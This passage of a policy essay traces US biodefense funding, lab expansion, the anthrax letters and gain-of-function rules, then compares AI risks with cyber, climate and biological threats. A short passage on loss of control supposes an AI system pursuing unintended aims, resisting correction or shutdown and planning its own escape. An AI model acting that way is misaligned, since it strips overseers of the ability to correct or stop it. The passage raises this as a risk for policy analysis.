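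Congress also protected the money from cuts proposed by the first Trump administration. The president's 2018 budget would have cut health security funding by $1.25 billion, or 9%, the largest proposed reduction in more than a decade, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *President’s proposed FY2018 budget includes largest cut to health security programs* (2017). Congress rejected many of the cuts, and the president proposed a smaller cut of 4% the next year, according to the center's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018).

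Between 2014 and 2024, BARDA's annual budget for advanced development of vaccines and drugs rose from $415 million to about $1 billion, and BioShield's budget for buying them rose from $255 million to $825 million. But the CDC's state and local grants, which support many of the people who would have to deliver these products, were $735 million in 2024, less than half their 2002 value after inflation.

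The second Trump administration has put more of this work in doubt. In May 2025 it canceled an agreement worth up to $766 million with Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other potential pandemic strains. In August it began closing 22 BARDA projects on messenger RNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said these vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections, a claim many scientists disputed. The administration also put $500 million into a vaccine project based on older technology, so part of the change was a shift between technologies rather than a cut in funding.

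The Trump administration's budget request for 2026 proposed ending the hospital preparedness grants and the CDC's preparedness program, and said states could run this work more effectively. Some of the legal authority for the wider system had already lapsed in September 2023, and congressional leaders dropped a renewal from a spending bill in December 2024. BARDA could continue without the renewal as long as Congress funded it. In early 2026, *Nature* reported that NIAID had told its staff to remove "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its website and would give both subjects a lower priority.

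## Did biodefense distort public health and create new dangers?

Biodefense budgets stayed high after 2002, but many scientists thought the money was going to the wrong diseases. In March 2005, *Science* published an open letter to NIH director Elias Zerhouni in which 758 microbiologists complained of "a massive efflux of funding, institutions, and investigators" from other work on microbes. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organized the letter. According to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*, the signers had all received NIH grants for research on bacteria or fungi, or had helped decide who got them. Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that another 77 scientists, who worked at NIH itself, joined the criticism. Zerhouni agreed to meet the organizers.

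### Counting the grants

The microbiologists searched a public database for grants awarded by NIAID, NIH's infectious disease institute. They compared fiscal years 1996 to 2000 with 2001 to January 2005. "Model microorganisms" are well-understood species that scientists study to learn how microbes work in general.

| Subject of grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change, according to the letter | Change in grants per year |
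|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority bioweapons agents | 33 | 497 | up 1,500% | up about 1,640% |
| Model microorganisms | 490 | 289 | down 41% | down 32% |
| Other disease-causing microorganisms | 627 | 457 | down 27% | down 16% |

The letter's two decreases are correct, but its increase is slightly wrong. The second number is fifteen times the first, a rise of about 1,400%. The second period was also shorter, at four years and four months instead of five years, so the letter made the decreases look larger than they were. The last column corrects for this by comparing yearly averages.

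NIAID published its reply, *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), on 17 March. NIAID pointed out the unequal periods and objected to the choice of data. NIH sends each application to a panel of scientists called a study section, and the microbiologists had counted grants from only four of these panels. By NIAID's count, 21 panels reviewed its grants on bacterial physiology in 2000 and 30 did in 2004. A grant could therefore disappear from the letter's figures because a different panel had reviewed it. With all the panels included, awards in bacterial physiology had risen since 2003. NIAID added that the database held no financial information, and that a search for "plague" also returned grants that did not study the plague bacterium.

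NIAID's main argument was that the biodefense money was additional. After the anthrax letters, the Bush administration had decided to give a large new sum for biodefense research to NIH, the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security. NIAID argued that if NIH had not received it, another agency would have, possibly one less interested in university microbiologists.

NIAID's budget table supports this argument. Between 2000 and 2005, its biodefense spending rose from $33 million to $1.66 billion. Its spending on everything else rose by 52%, from $1.74 billion to $2.65 billion, about the same as the 50% rise in non-biodefense spending across NIH. If biodefense had taken money from NIAID's other programs, they would probably have grown more slowly than the rest of NIH.

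NIAID's grant counts are less reassuring. The institute supported 3,478 non-biodefense projects in 2003 and expected to support 3,280 in 2005, a drop it blamed on inflation and a flat budget. Over the same two years, it expected biodefense projects to rise from 491 to 887. The non-biodefense total also includes AIDS and immunology, so it could grow even while basic research on bacteria shrank. The institute's figures for bacterial physiology did not separate biodefense grants from other grants, so they could not show whether biodefense grants were replacing the others, as critics complained.

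Both sides' figures depend heavily on what counts as biodefense. NIAID's list of priority organisms had more than 50 entries, including salmonella, influenza and drug-resistant tuberculosis, which make many people ill naturally. Between 2000 and 2004, its funding for outside research rose by 105% for tuberculosis and 560% for shigella, partly because of biodefense money. The letter had named both diseases as public health priorities. Before 2003, general microbiology funds had paid for research on anthrax and plague. Moving these projects to the biodefense budget freed money for other grants.

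The letter's method had a different weakness. After 2001, scientists who had always studied how bacteria cause disease had a good reason to mention anthrax in their grant applications, and the search would then have classified their research as biodefense, even though it was much the same as before.

Miller, in *Biodefense spending by the numbers*, compared the two sets of data and found them inconclusive. The letter showed a large shift toward a few rare germs, but not that NIAID had paid for it by cutting other research. The letter's complaint that biodefense was drawing researchers away from other subjects is stronger, because microbiologists have limited time and new money can change what they work on even if no budget falls. NIAID didn't deny this. It answered that fields change and that skills carry over, as when influenza researchers took up SARS in 2003.

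### How likely was an attack?

Biodefense received far too much money if judged by deaths so far. *Lung Infection*, a 2006 article, reports that NIH spent $287 million on lung infections in 2004 and $1.63 billion on biodefense. Leitenberg points out in *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism* that infections caught in hospitals killed an estimated 99,000 Americans a year, while bioterrorism had killed five in total.

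But past deaths are a poor measure of the risk from a rare catastrophe. Before 2020, funding research according to past deaths would have given very little money to work on coronaviruses. *Balancing Public Health and Bioterrorism Defenses* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2005) reports that a *Washington Post* editorial criticized the 758 microbiologists for not understanding what security officials were saying about al Qaeda.

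Officials had little evidence of how likely an attack was. Homeland Security completed its first formal assessment in January 2006, more than four years after the anthrax letters. It ranked 28 germs and toxins by multiplying the estimated probability of an attack with each by the expected harm. Dozens of experts supplied the probabilities from their own judgment, and a National Academy of Sciences committee criticized the model at length in 2008. Leitenberg argues that the assessment measured how badly an attack could hurt the country but barely considered whether anyone could carry one out. No terrorist group then known had mastered basic microbiology. The administration may still have been right to prepare for an attack, but it set the scale of its program without a reliable estimate of the risk.

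### Anthrax vaccine and AIDS grants

NIAID also said in its 2005 reply that biodefense funds "did not and will not divert resources" from other important research on infectious diseases, but in 2003 it had diverted resources from such research on a small scale.

In 2003 the White House wanted 25 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, but Project BioShield did not yet exist to buy them. In *The growing pains of biodefense* (Birmingham, 2003), NIAID's director, Fauci, said that the White House budget office had agreed to add $250 million to his budget for the purchase. Congress removed the money because it did not think NIH should buy medicines, but the order to buy the vaccine remained. Fauci called this "an unfunded mandate". The budget office told him to find the money, by then $233 million, within NIAID. *Vaccine deal turnaround* (Miller) reports that two senators who oversaw NIH's budget,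 Arlen Specter and Tom Harkin, objected.

Other research lost much less than $233 million. Fauci spread the cost over two years and said biodefense funds would cover half of the first year's share and all of the second year's. If the two shares were equal, AIDS and other programs lost about $58 million. NIAID raised the money by cutting six months from the projects it funded in 2003, including some biodefense projects.

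AIDS researchers were still angry. Mario Stevenson, an HIV specialist, told Birmingham that the decision would have been easier to accept if a scientific review had found that Americans needed an anthrax vaccine more than a cure for AIDS. There was no such review. The sum was a small part of a $3.6 billion budget, but this is the clearest example of an urgent security project taking money from other medical research.

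### Vaccines and masks in the stockpile

The Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of emergency medical supplies, had a larger imbalance. In *How Emergent BioSolutions Put an ‘Extraordinary Burden’ on the U.S.’s Troubled Stockpile* (2021), The New York Times contrasted the stockpile's purchases of anthrax vaccine with the shortages of early 2020, when some health workers wore trash bags for protection. Emergent's anthrax vaccine had accounted for nearly half of the stockpile's half-billion-dollar annual budget for most of the previous decade, according to the newspaper's *U.S. Bet Big on Covid Vaccine Manufacturer Even as Problems Mounted*. The reporters interviewed more than 60 people, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation*, and concluded that the financial interests of a few biotech companies had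 largely driven the spending, and that masks and other protective equipment had repeatedly lost out. The Biden administration promised a review.

In March 2020 the government had about 12 million N95 masks, the kind that filter out most airborne particles, and 30 million surgical masks. According to *At the Epicenter of COVID-19*, that was about 1% of what the country needed. The government had given out 100 million masks from its stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never replaced them. N95 masks cost roughly a dollar or less before 2020, so half a year's spending on anthrax vaccine could have paid for new ones.

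Spending on anthrax vaccine was probably not the only reason for the mask shortage. Australia's reserve also shrank, from 40 million masks in 2009 to 12 million in January 2020, and *Anthrax revisited* reports that other wealthy countries' biodefense budgets were tiny compared with the American one. Governments seem to neglect masks whether or not they are buying vaccines. Anthrax vaccine also expires, so the United States had to keep buying it to maintain any protection against anthrax.

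The security framing still influenced what the country bought. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* notes that Congress passed the BioShield law a year after SARS had shown how dangerous a natural outbreak could be, yet the program concentrated on threats that Homeland Security had identified as possible terrorist weapons. Anthrax was on that list, and the vaccine's manufacturer had one main customer to persuade. Masks would have helped in almost any outbreak of respiratory disease, but they did not seem urgent because they were not associated with an enemy attack.

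### Health agencies kept most of the money

The Department of Health and Human Services received 66% of civilian biodefense money from 2001 to 2014, and the Defense Department received 12%, according to Sell and Watson's figures. This split does not support Elbe's fear that a security label would move the response to disease from civilians to soldiers and spies. Panels of scientists at NIH continued to review most applications for basic research. In 2004, NIAID funded 25.9% of biodefense grant applications and 23.5% of other applications, so it does not appear to have lowered its standards much for biodefense.

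Health officials lost some control over their own priorities. Homeland Security decided which germs counted as material threats, and the White House ordered NIAID to pay for the anthrax vaccine. Leitenberg writes that Vice President Dick Cheney's office drove the administration's emphasis on bioterrorism. Cheney was an elected civilian and Homeland Security is a civilian department, so biodefense mostly passes the test of civilian control, but civilians were also responsible for the distortions.

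### Laboratories that nobody counted

Research on dangerous germs requires special laboratories, and the biodefense money paid for many new ones. American guidelines describe four biosafety levels. Level 3 laboratories handle germs that can spread through the air and kill, while level 4 laboratories handle exotic ones such as Ebola. In 2007 GAO told Congress that the number of level 4 laboratories had risen from 5 before the 2001 attacks to 15, including at least one still in planning. NIAID reported in *Emerging Infectious Diseases* that it had also funded two national and nine regional containment laboratories.

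Nobody knew how many level 3 laboratories there were. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) explains that officials had information about laboratories that worked with *select agents*, the germs and toxins the government considers most dangerous, because those laboratories had to register. No law covered the others. Officials also defined a laboratory differently, so one might count a whole building and another might count each room. Leitenberg puts the total in October 2007 at 4,000 to 5,000 or more, of which 1,356 could work with select agents. By August 2008 the government had approved 14,797 people to handle these agents. Leitenberg thinks perhaps several hundred scientists worked with them before 2001.

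GAO asked the president's national security adviser to put one body in charge of assessing how many laboratories the country needed and what risks they posed. The adviser's staff answered, without explaining why, that this was "not in the best interests of U.S. national security", according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013). The White House science office disputed both that the number of laboratories had grown and that the growth had increased the overall risk. GAO replied that registered laboratories alone had increased from 1,362 in 2008 to 1,495 in 2010.

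GAO argued that more laboratories meant a greater overall risk of accidents. If each laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, the chance of at least one is about 39% a year with 500 laboratories and about 63% with 1,000. Better equipment could roughly cancel this increase by halving the risk at each laboratory, but the White House could not show that this had happened without a full count of laboratories and accidents.

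The known accidents were alarming but mostly harmless. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in a biodefense laboratory. The university did not report the infection until the next year, after an outside group asked for its records, and later paid a $1 million fine. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had mistakenly sent live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories over about a decade, though nobody appears to have fallen ill. Critics could point to careless management in both cases, while defenders could reply that the expansion had not caused an outbreak.

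### An attack from inside?

If the FBI is right about the anthrax letters, both the anthrax and the attacker came from the biodefense program. In August 2008, days after Bruce Ivins killed himself, the FBI named him as the sole culprit. Ivins had worked with anthrax for about 20 years at the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Investigators had first suspected Steven Hatfill, a former Army scientist who had nothing to do with the letters. The government settled his lawsuit in 2008 for about $5.8 million.

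Investigators said that genetic markers linked the mailed spores to a flask in Ivins's care, and that he had spent unusually long nights alone in the laboratory before the mailings. They suggested that he hoped an attack would save an anthrax vaccine program, on which he had spent much of his career, by reviving interest in it.

The case never went to trial, and several people and institutions have questioned it. Other scientists had access to the flask. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the spores without anyone noticing. Senator Patrick Leahy, one of the targets, said he did not believe that one person had acted alone. A National Research Council committee reviewed the science at the FBI's request and concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. GAO criticized the FBI's genetic and statistical methods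 in 2014. But a panel led by a psychiatrist found that Ivins's medical records supported the FBI's conclusion.

The evidence that the spores came from someone with access to a laboratory is stronger than the evidence against Ivins. The Army had studied the strain for years and had shared it with a limited number of other laboratories. Leitenberg cites a catalog of past crimes in which insiders committed most of the germ thefts, and finds no evidence that any terrorist or criminal group had ever obtained a dangerous microbe from nature. So whether or not Ivins was guilty, training thousands of people to handle these germs increased the number who could misuse them. In 2009 a GAO official told Congress that this would "inevitably" raise the risk of an attack by a scientist.

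Public warnings may also have encouraged terrorists. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, al Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote to a deputy that the group had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". He added that Americans had kept saying how easily anyone could make them. Al Qaeda then tried to develop anthrax and failed. The letter is unusually direct evidence that talking about a threat can help to create it, though it is a single document and the group might have had the idea anyway.

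### The select agent rules

Congress had tightened control of dangerous germs well before the FBI named Ivins. A 1996 law covered only transfers between laboratories. In 2001 the Patriot Act barred certain people, including those with criminal records, from handling select agents, and a 2002 law required every laboratory that possessed the agents to register.

Under the rules that followed, the FBI checks each person who needs access. Each laboratory must write security, safety and emergency plans, train its staff, keep records, and report any theft, loss or release immediately. Inspectors can arrive without warning. Institutions can be fined up to $500,000 per violation, and individuals can go to prison. By April 2009 the CDC had referred 48 institutions for possible violations, and 13 of them had received penalties totaling about $2 million.

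The rules had limits. Ivins had permission to work with anthrax, and a check of criminal databases would not have revealed what the FBI later said about him. In 2009 the Fort Detrick laboratory reported finding 9,202 vials that were not listed in its records, although the law had required a complete inventory since 2002.

Scientists worried more that the rules were too strict. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher in Texas, reported that 30 vials were missing, and federal agents arrested him. A jury later convicted him, mainly of defrauding his university but also of sending plague samples to Tanzania without the required permit. Many scientists took the case as a warning against reporting mistakes. After the FBI accused Ivins, *Biodefense Research* (Casadevall, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2008) argued that hasty regulation could do far more damage to the country than another incident.

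Leitenberg found such fears exaggerated. The rules applied to only a small fraction of biologists, and the Army's laboratory had not visibly suffered from the safety rules it adopted after Senate hearings in 1988. He also cited a 2009 survey in which 93% of responding scientists with biodefense funding agreed that the government should regulate work on select agents.

Beatrice Dias and colleagues measured the effect in 2010 by counting papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws. The number of papers and authors grew, and research did not become concentrated in a few institutions. But each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in federal research money as before, and scientists left the field faster than they left research on a comparison bacterium that the rules did not cover. Some of the extra cost must reflect the rules, because guards, inspections and paperwork are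 expensive. The sudden increase in funding would also have raised the cost per paper, because new laboratories take years to produce results. The rules probably made research less efficient, but the study does not support the fear that they would cripple the field.

### Secret research and the weapons treaty

The select agent rules restrict access to germs, but scientists remain free to publish most of what they learn. Other parts of the biodefense program were secret. A week before the September 2001 attacks, journalists revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from ordinary commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. Both projects used harmless substitutes for real weapons. Officials said they needed to understand the threat to defend against it.

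The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop biological weapons but allows research for protective purposes. Protective research can look similar to weapons development, because a scientist who wants to know whether a weapon would work may have to build part of one. The treaty has no inspectors to judge such cases. In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have created an inspection system, partly because inspections might expose biodefense secrets.

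After the anthrax letters, Homeland Security set up a center at Fort Detrick to study future threats and did much of this work in secret. A panel inside the department reviewed projects for compliance with the treaty, but outsiders could not check its work. Leitenberg wanted the White House to review all such research, including classified projects. He reports that the number of countries with biodefense programs rose from 13 in 1993 to 25 in 2007. The increase could reflect a security dilemma in which other governments reacted to secret American research, although the anthrax letters may simply have frightened many of them. There is no evidence that the American studies led another country to build a weapon, but the secrecy made it harder to reassure anyone.

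### The H5N1 papers

Most civilian research remained open, so journals had to decide what to do about results that could help an attacker. In the *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003), editors and scientists agreed that an editor could occasionally change or reject a paper if its likely harm outweighed its benefits, but pointed out that open publication also helps to fight terrorism. The government then created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which in 2007 recommended leaving most oversight to committees at universities and other institutions. Leitenberg notes that many of these committees barely functioned.

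*Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, a 2014 article, calls it remarkable that officials had identified so few worrying studies despite billions of dollars in new biodefense research. Either dangerous results were rare or nobody was looking very hard for them.

The major test came in 2011, after two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had separately changed H5N1 bird flu so that it spread more easily between mammals. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. The researchers said their work would help health officials recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics feared that someone might misuse the methods or that the new viruses might escape.

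In December 2011 the board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. It had never made such a request before. Its acting chairman, Paul Keim, had written with Casadevall and other scientists against hasty regulation in 2008. In January 2012 influenza researchers agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, and the pause eventually lasted about a year.

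The board's plan depended on giving the missing details to health officials and scientists who needed them, but nobody had a system for deciding who qualified. Freedom of information and export laws made one hard to create. In February an expert meeting at the World Health Organization favored full publication after a delay. In March the board heard new information, read revised papers, and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish the main findings of Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export license before he could send his paper to *Science*. Both papers appeared in full by June.

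Like the NSA's review of cryptography papers in the 1980s, this review could only produce advice. It took place after the teams had made the viruses and described them at conferences or to colleagues. By then, officials could do little about the risk of an accident or the spread of information. Reviewing the experiments before funding them would have been more effective, and American policy slowly moved in that direction.

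### From review to prohibition

In March 2012 the government began requiring agencies to review their research on 15 dangerous agents for seven kinds of risky experiment. In 2014 dozens of CDC workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storage room on the NIH campus. That October the White House paused new funding for *gain-of-function* experiments that could make influenza or the coronavirus diseases SARS and MERS more dangerous. Gain-of-function research is any research that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and most of it is harmless.

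NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when a health department panel began reviewing proposed experiments that could create more dangerous pandemic germs. The panel worked in private and reviewed only a handful of projects. Critics said the public could not tell whether it was asking the right questions, but many researchers considered the existing rules strict enough.

COVID-19 made the dispute much more bitter. Some people believed the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, where American grants had supported research on bat coronaviruses, while others thought the evidence pointed to infected animals. In 2024 the Biden administration wrote a broader policy that combined the earlier reviews. President Trump ordered a replacement on 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, and told agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime.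 His order gave officials 120 days to write new rules, but they took almost fifteen months.

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the administration released the new policy in July 2026 and ended federal funding for such experiments. *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research* (Salgado, 2026) quotes NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, calling the policy the first "explicit prohibition" and describing the research as a substantial risk to national security. Officials had once cited national security as a reason to expand research on dangerous germs.

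虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article, describes the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research. The policy bans funding for seven categories of research, including experiments that could make a germ spread more easily or evade the immune system. It applies to all disease-causing organisms rather than a fixed list. An independent board, instead of the agencies that fund the research, will assess projects that may fall under the ban. Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life science grants for up to five years. The policy also prohibits funding for researchers in China and some other countries. It does not cover privately funded research, which would require Congress to pass a law.

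The independent board addresses an old complaint about NIH, which had both promoted this research and judged its safety. But even some scientists who wanted tighter regulation thought the vague wording could make the rules harder to follow, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control, said the policy could prove either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, who had criticized the select agent rules in 2009, thought the new policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

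The critics get some support from the 40 projects that agencies had paused in 2025, which remained paused under the new policy. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and usually responds to treatment. Tuberculosis was also among the diseases that the microbiologists of 2005 had wanted the government to study more. Agencies had 120 days, until late November, to publish guidance on which experiments the policy allows.

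## How far does AI resemble these three fields?

AI resembles computer networks more closely than it resembles climate change or biological attack, mainly because private companies own most of it and armed forces want to use it. But the comparison depends on which danger people have in mind. A criminal who uses AI to break into a bank poses a different problem from an AI system that fails in a hospital, or one that its developers can no longer control. The table compares the conditions that shaped policy in each field, mostly in the United States.

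| | Climate change | Computer networks | Biological attack | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable adversary | None; almost everyone adds to the problem | Foreign states and criminals, though attacks can be hard to trace | Possible attackers, but few known ones | Rival states and criminals for misuse; none for accidents |
| Useful as a weapon | No | Yes, for spying and sabotage | Hardly, because germs are difficult to aim | Yes, and useful for most other work too |
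| Owners | Energy companies, states and anyone who burns fuel | Mostly private companies | Governments, universities and drug companies | A few large companies, plus anyone who downloads a free model |
| Civilian agency | Environment and energy departments | Small and weak at first | Large health agencies | Small testing bodies |
| Visibility of harm | Gradual and well measured | Frequent small losses, rare large ones | Almost none until an attack | Many small harms; the worst have not happened |
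| Private money | Very large, much of it opposed to limits | Large, on both sides | Small; the government is the main buyer | Very large, mostly invested in faster progress |

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have a clearer role when a threat involves an adversary. Climate change doesn't, so there was little work for armies to take over. AI involves several adversaries, since the United States and China each fear what the other will do with it, and both fear its use by criminals and terrorists.

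AI differs from the climate and biological cases because it is useful as a weapon. Germs can infect the attacker's own side, which is one reason President Richard Nixon was willing to give up American biological weapons in 1969. Software flaws are far more useful to spies, so an agency that could get a flaw fixed has a reason to keep it secret. AI creates the same conflict on a larger scale. A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and armies want AI for planning and intelligence, so even a government that considers AI dangerous may want more of it.

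The federal government could cancel a biodefense contract or close one of its own laboratories. To change what an AI company does, it needs the company's cooperation or a law, as it does with the owners of pipelines and power grids. But the most advanced AI has far fewer owners than computer networks do, which should make it easier to oversee. This advantage shrinks whenever a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone can then copy the model.

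The health agencies were large and experienced when the anthrax letters arrived. In AI, the United States has only a small testing center inside NIST. In the 1980s, NIST had far fewer computer security experts than the NSA. No civilian or military agency has a similar lead in AI expertise, because the leading experts work for companies, and the armed forces depend on those companies as much as civilian officials do.

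Private money also has more influence in AI than it had in biodefense, where companies rarely developed a product until the government promised to buy it. The largest American technology companies now spend several hundred billion dollars a year, much of it on data centers for AI. That is several times what US civilian biodefense programs received in fourteen years. Oil companies had a fairly simple interest in resisting limits on emissions, but a security label could help an AI company by bringing military contracts and protection from foreign rivals, or hurt it by bringing inspections.

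### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

*Misuse* means deliberately using an AI system to do harm, for example to write malicious software or plan a biological attack. It is the danger closest to the cyber and biodefense cases, and controlling access is a natural response. Scientists who want to work with anthrax must pass an FBI check, and an AI company can similarly vet people who want a model without its usual safeguards. But a thief who copies a model's weights has the whole working system, without the growing and preparation that stolen anthrax requires. A stolen model would be more like EternalBlue, the NSA hacking tool that North Korea and Russia used after it leaked.

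*Accidents* happen when a system fails while people are using it as intended. Hospital software might recommend the wrong treatment, or an AI agent might delete a company's records. The harm is a side effect of useful work, as pollution is. Laboratory accidents are an even better comparison, because the biodefense program created that risk itself. GAO's argument that more laboratories mean more accidents also applies to a growing number of AI agents, unless each one becomes safer at the same rate. Engineers reduce such risks by studying past failures, so secrecy is more harmful here than with misuse.

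*Loss of control* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and they cannot correct it or shut it down. The nearest precedent is the H5N1 research of 2011, because the altered virus could have threatened everyone, including the scientists who made it, if it had escaped. Unlike a virus, a capable AI system might plan its own escape. Such a system would behave like an adversary, but with no government behind it to negotiate with or deter.

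A measure that works against one of these dangers can have no effect on another, or make it worse. Guarding a model's weights helps keep out thieves and spies, but it does not stop the model from failing. Strict secrecy could also exclude the outside researchers who would have found the fault.

### The argument over analogies

Writers on AI policy compare AI with nuclear weapons at least as often as with any of these fields. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. The usual justification is that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could do harm on a global scale. The works also list large differences. Software is harder to detect than uranium, AI changes faster, and private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology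 from early on. After Hiroshima, governments also agreed that the atomic bomb was dangerous, but no event has produced similar agreement about AI.

Hatz argues that comparisons can be useful despite these differences, for example by supplying concepts. In the Cold War, neither superpower dared to attack because the other could destroy it in return. Some strategists have adapted this idea to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities. They suggest that rival states might refrain from racing to build it because each could sabotage the other's data centers.

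Nuclear history also has lessons for AI. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, by one account because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, so other countries would probably reject an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead. Soviet spies also infiltrated the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. From this, one reviewed work concludes that developers should not postpone safety research until they are close to building powerful AI, because rivals would learn the key ideas and leave them little time. Hatz thinks this history makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt.

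This is a reasonable defense, but it makes analogies hard to reject. If similarities provide lessons and differences provide warnings, no comparison could be useless. Hatz also included only works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case, so the review was unlikely to include many researchers who had tried to draw such lessons and given up.

A comparison is more convincing when the same cause operates in both fields. For example, building a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and training an advanced AI model requires large numbers of specialized chips from a few suppliers. Restricting the supply can slow a rival in either case. The comparison weakens once the model exists, because a thief needs far fewer chips to run it than its developer needed to train it.

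Biology may be a poorer guide to AI than it first appears. A germ attacks only the body of its host, and human bodies have evolved defenses that doctors have studied for generations. AI could do harm through computers, power grids, financial markets, courts or elections, and nobody knows how well most of these would withstand it. Health officials also have systems that are missing or only partly built for AI. Doctors know which diseases they must report and to whom, laboratories follow written safety standards, and a treaty bans biological weapons. California and the European Union now require developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents, but these rules are new.

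This contrast is partly overstated, because American officials did not always know how many high-containment laboratories existed or what had gone wrong in them. It also depends on the danger. If a terrorist used AI to design a germ, it would still attack the human body, and vaccines, masks and disease surveillance would help as they would in any other outbreak. Biology is least useful as a guide to AI systems that act on their own through computers and institutions.

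### Is AI repeating the cyber war scare?

Tom Johansmeyer argues in *AI and Cyber*, a 2025 commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI, that the cyber precedent suggests officials may be exaggerating the threat from AI. In 1993 two RAND analysts wrote that "Cyberwar is coming!", and the idea persisted for nearly twenty years before Thomas Rid published his rebuttal. Johansmeyer sees the same pattern in writing about AI and cybersecurity, which often relies on words like "could" and "may" instead of experience. He argues that exaggeration draws attention away from real problems and could lead states to escalate. Defenders can use AI too, and he wants governments to treat AI less as a security issue within cybersecurity.

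His complaint about missing evidence is now out of date. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organizations. AI has also made software flaws so much easier to find that in July 2026 the White House launched the Gold Eagle clearinghouse to handle the resulting reports.

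The known damage is less dramatic. Anthropic said the hackers had broken into only a few of their targets, and that the passwords Claude reported finding sometimes did not work. Google counted slightly fewer exploited zero-days in 2025 than in 2023, although those figures predate the more capable models of 2026.

Johansmeyer thought AI was unlikely to make a cyber catastrophe realistic, and none has happened. But the absence of a rare event so far is weak evidence that it won't happen, especially since attackers now have much better tools than when he wrote. He also cites a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, as an example of alarm about misuse, but the statement compared "the risk of extinction from AI" to pandemics and nuclear war and did not mention computer networks or misuse. Past exaggeration about cyber war is a good reason to ask officials for evidence, but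 it doesn't show whether people could lose control of AI.

### How Americans describe the danger

The comparison officials choose may depend partly on where they work. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 American texts on AI from government bodies, technical organizations and experts, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They marked passages with 30 labels, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They took the first labels from securitization theory and added others after an initial reading. They then counted how often each label appeared and which ones appeared together. "Security" overlapped with "risk" 145 times, with "threat" 90 times and with "adversary" 25 times.

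President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly treated AI as a risk to manage. "Regulation" made up 20.3% of the labels in the order, and "militarization" made up 1.6%. By contrast, in a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.3% and "militarization" 10.7%. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also counted 696 references to China in that report.

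They suggest that each institution's mission shaped its language. The president in office may also have mattered, because most of the threat-based texts came from Donald Trump's first term and more of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they consider this evidence inconclusive. The counts also depend heavily on each document's subject. The highest share of "militarization" labels they report, 43.7%, was in a paper on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, a civilian body. A paper on that subject would naturally discuss military uses, whatever its author thought of the danger.

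Most of the technical texts from outside government described a danger to humanity as a whole. Participants in an international series of meetings on AI safety, for instance, warned of catastrophic risks and asked governments to cooperate. The exceptions included *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm. He wanted to protect the US-led "free world" from China.

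A national measure can still protect people elsewhere. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells imagine a government that fears terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen. It might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology and require closer screening of DNA orders, which would make other countries safer too. Even a measure aimed at a rival can have this effect. If the United States made its AI companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies, the weights would also be harder for terrorists to steal.

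Other national measures make everyone less safe. A government that mainly fears a rival will get ahead will probably spend more on military AI and take less care, and the rival is likely to do the same. In the most extreme case, a country that expected to lose the race might attack the leading country's data centers.

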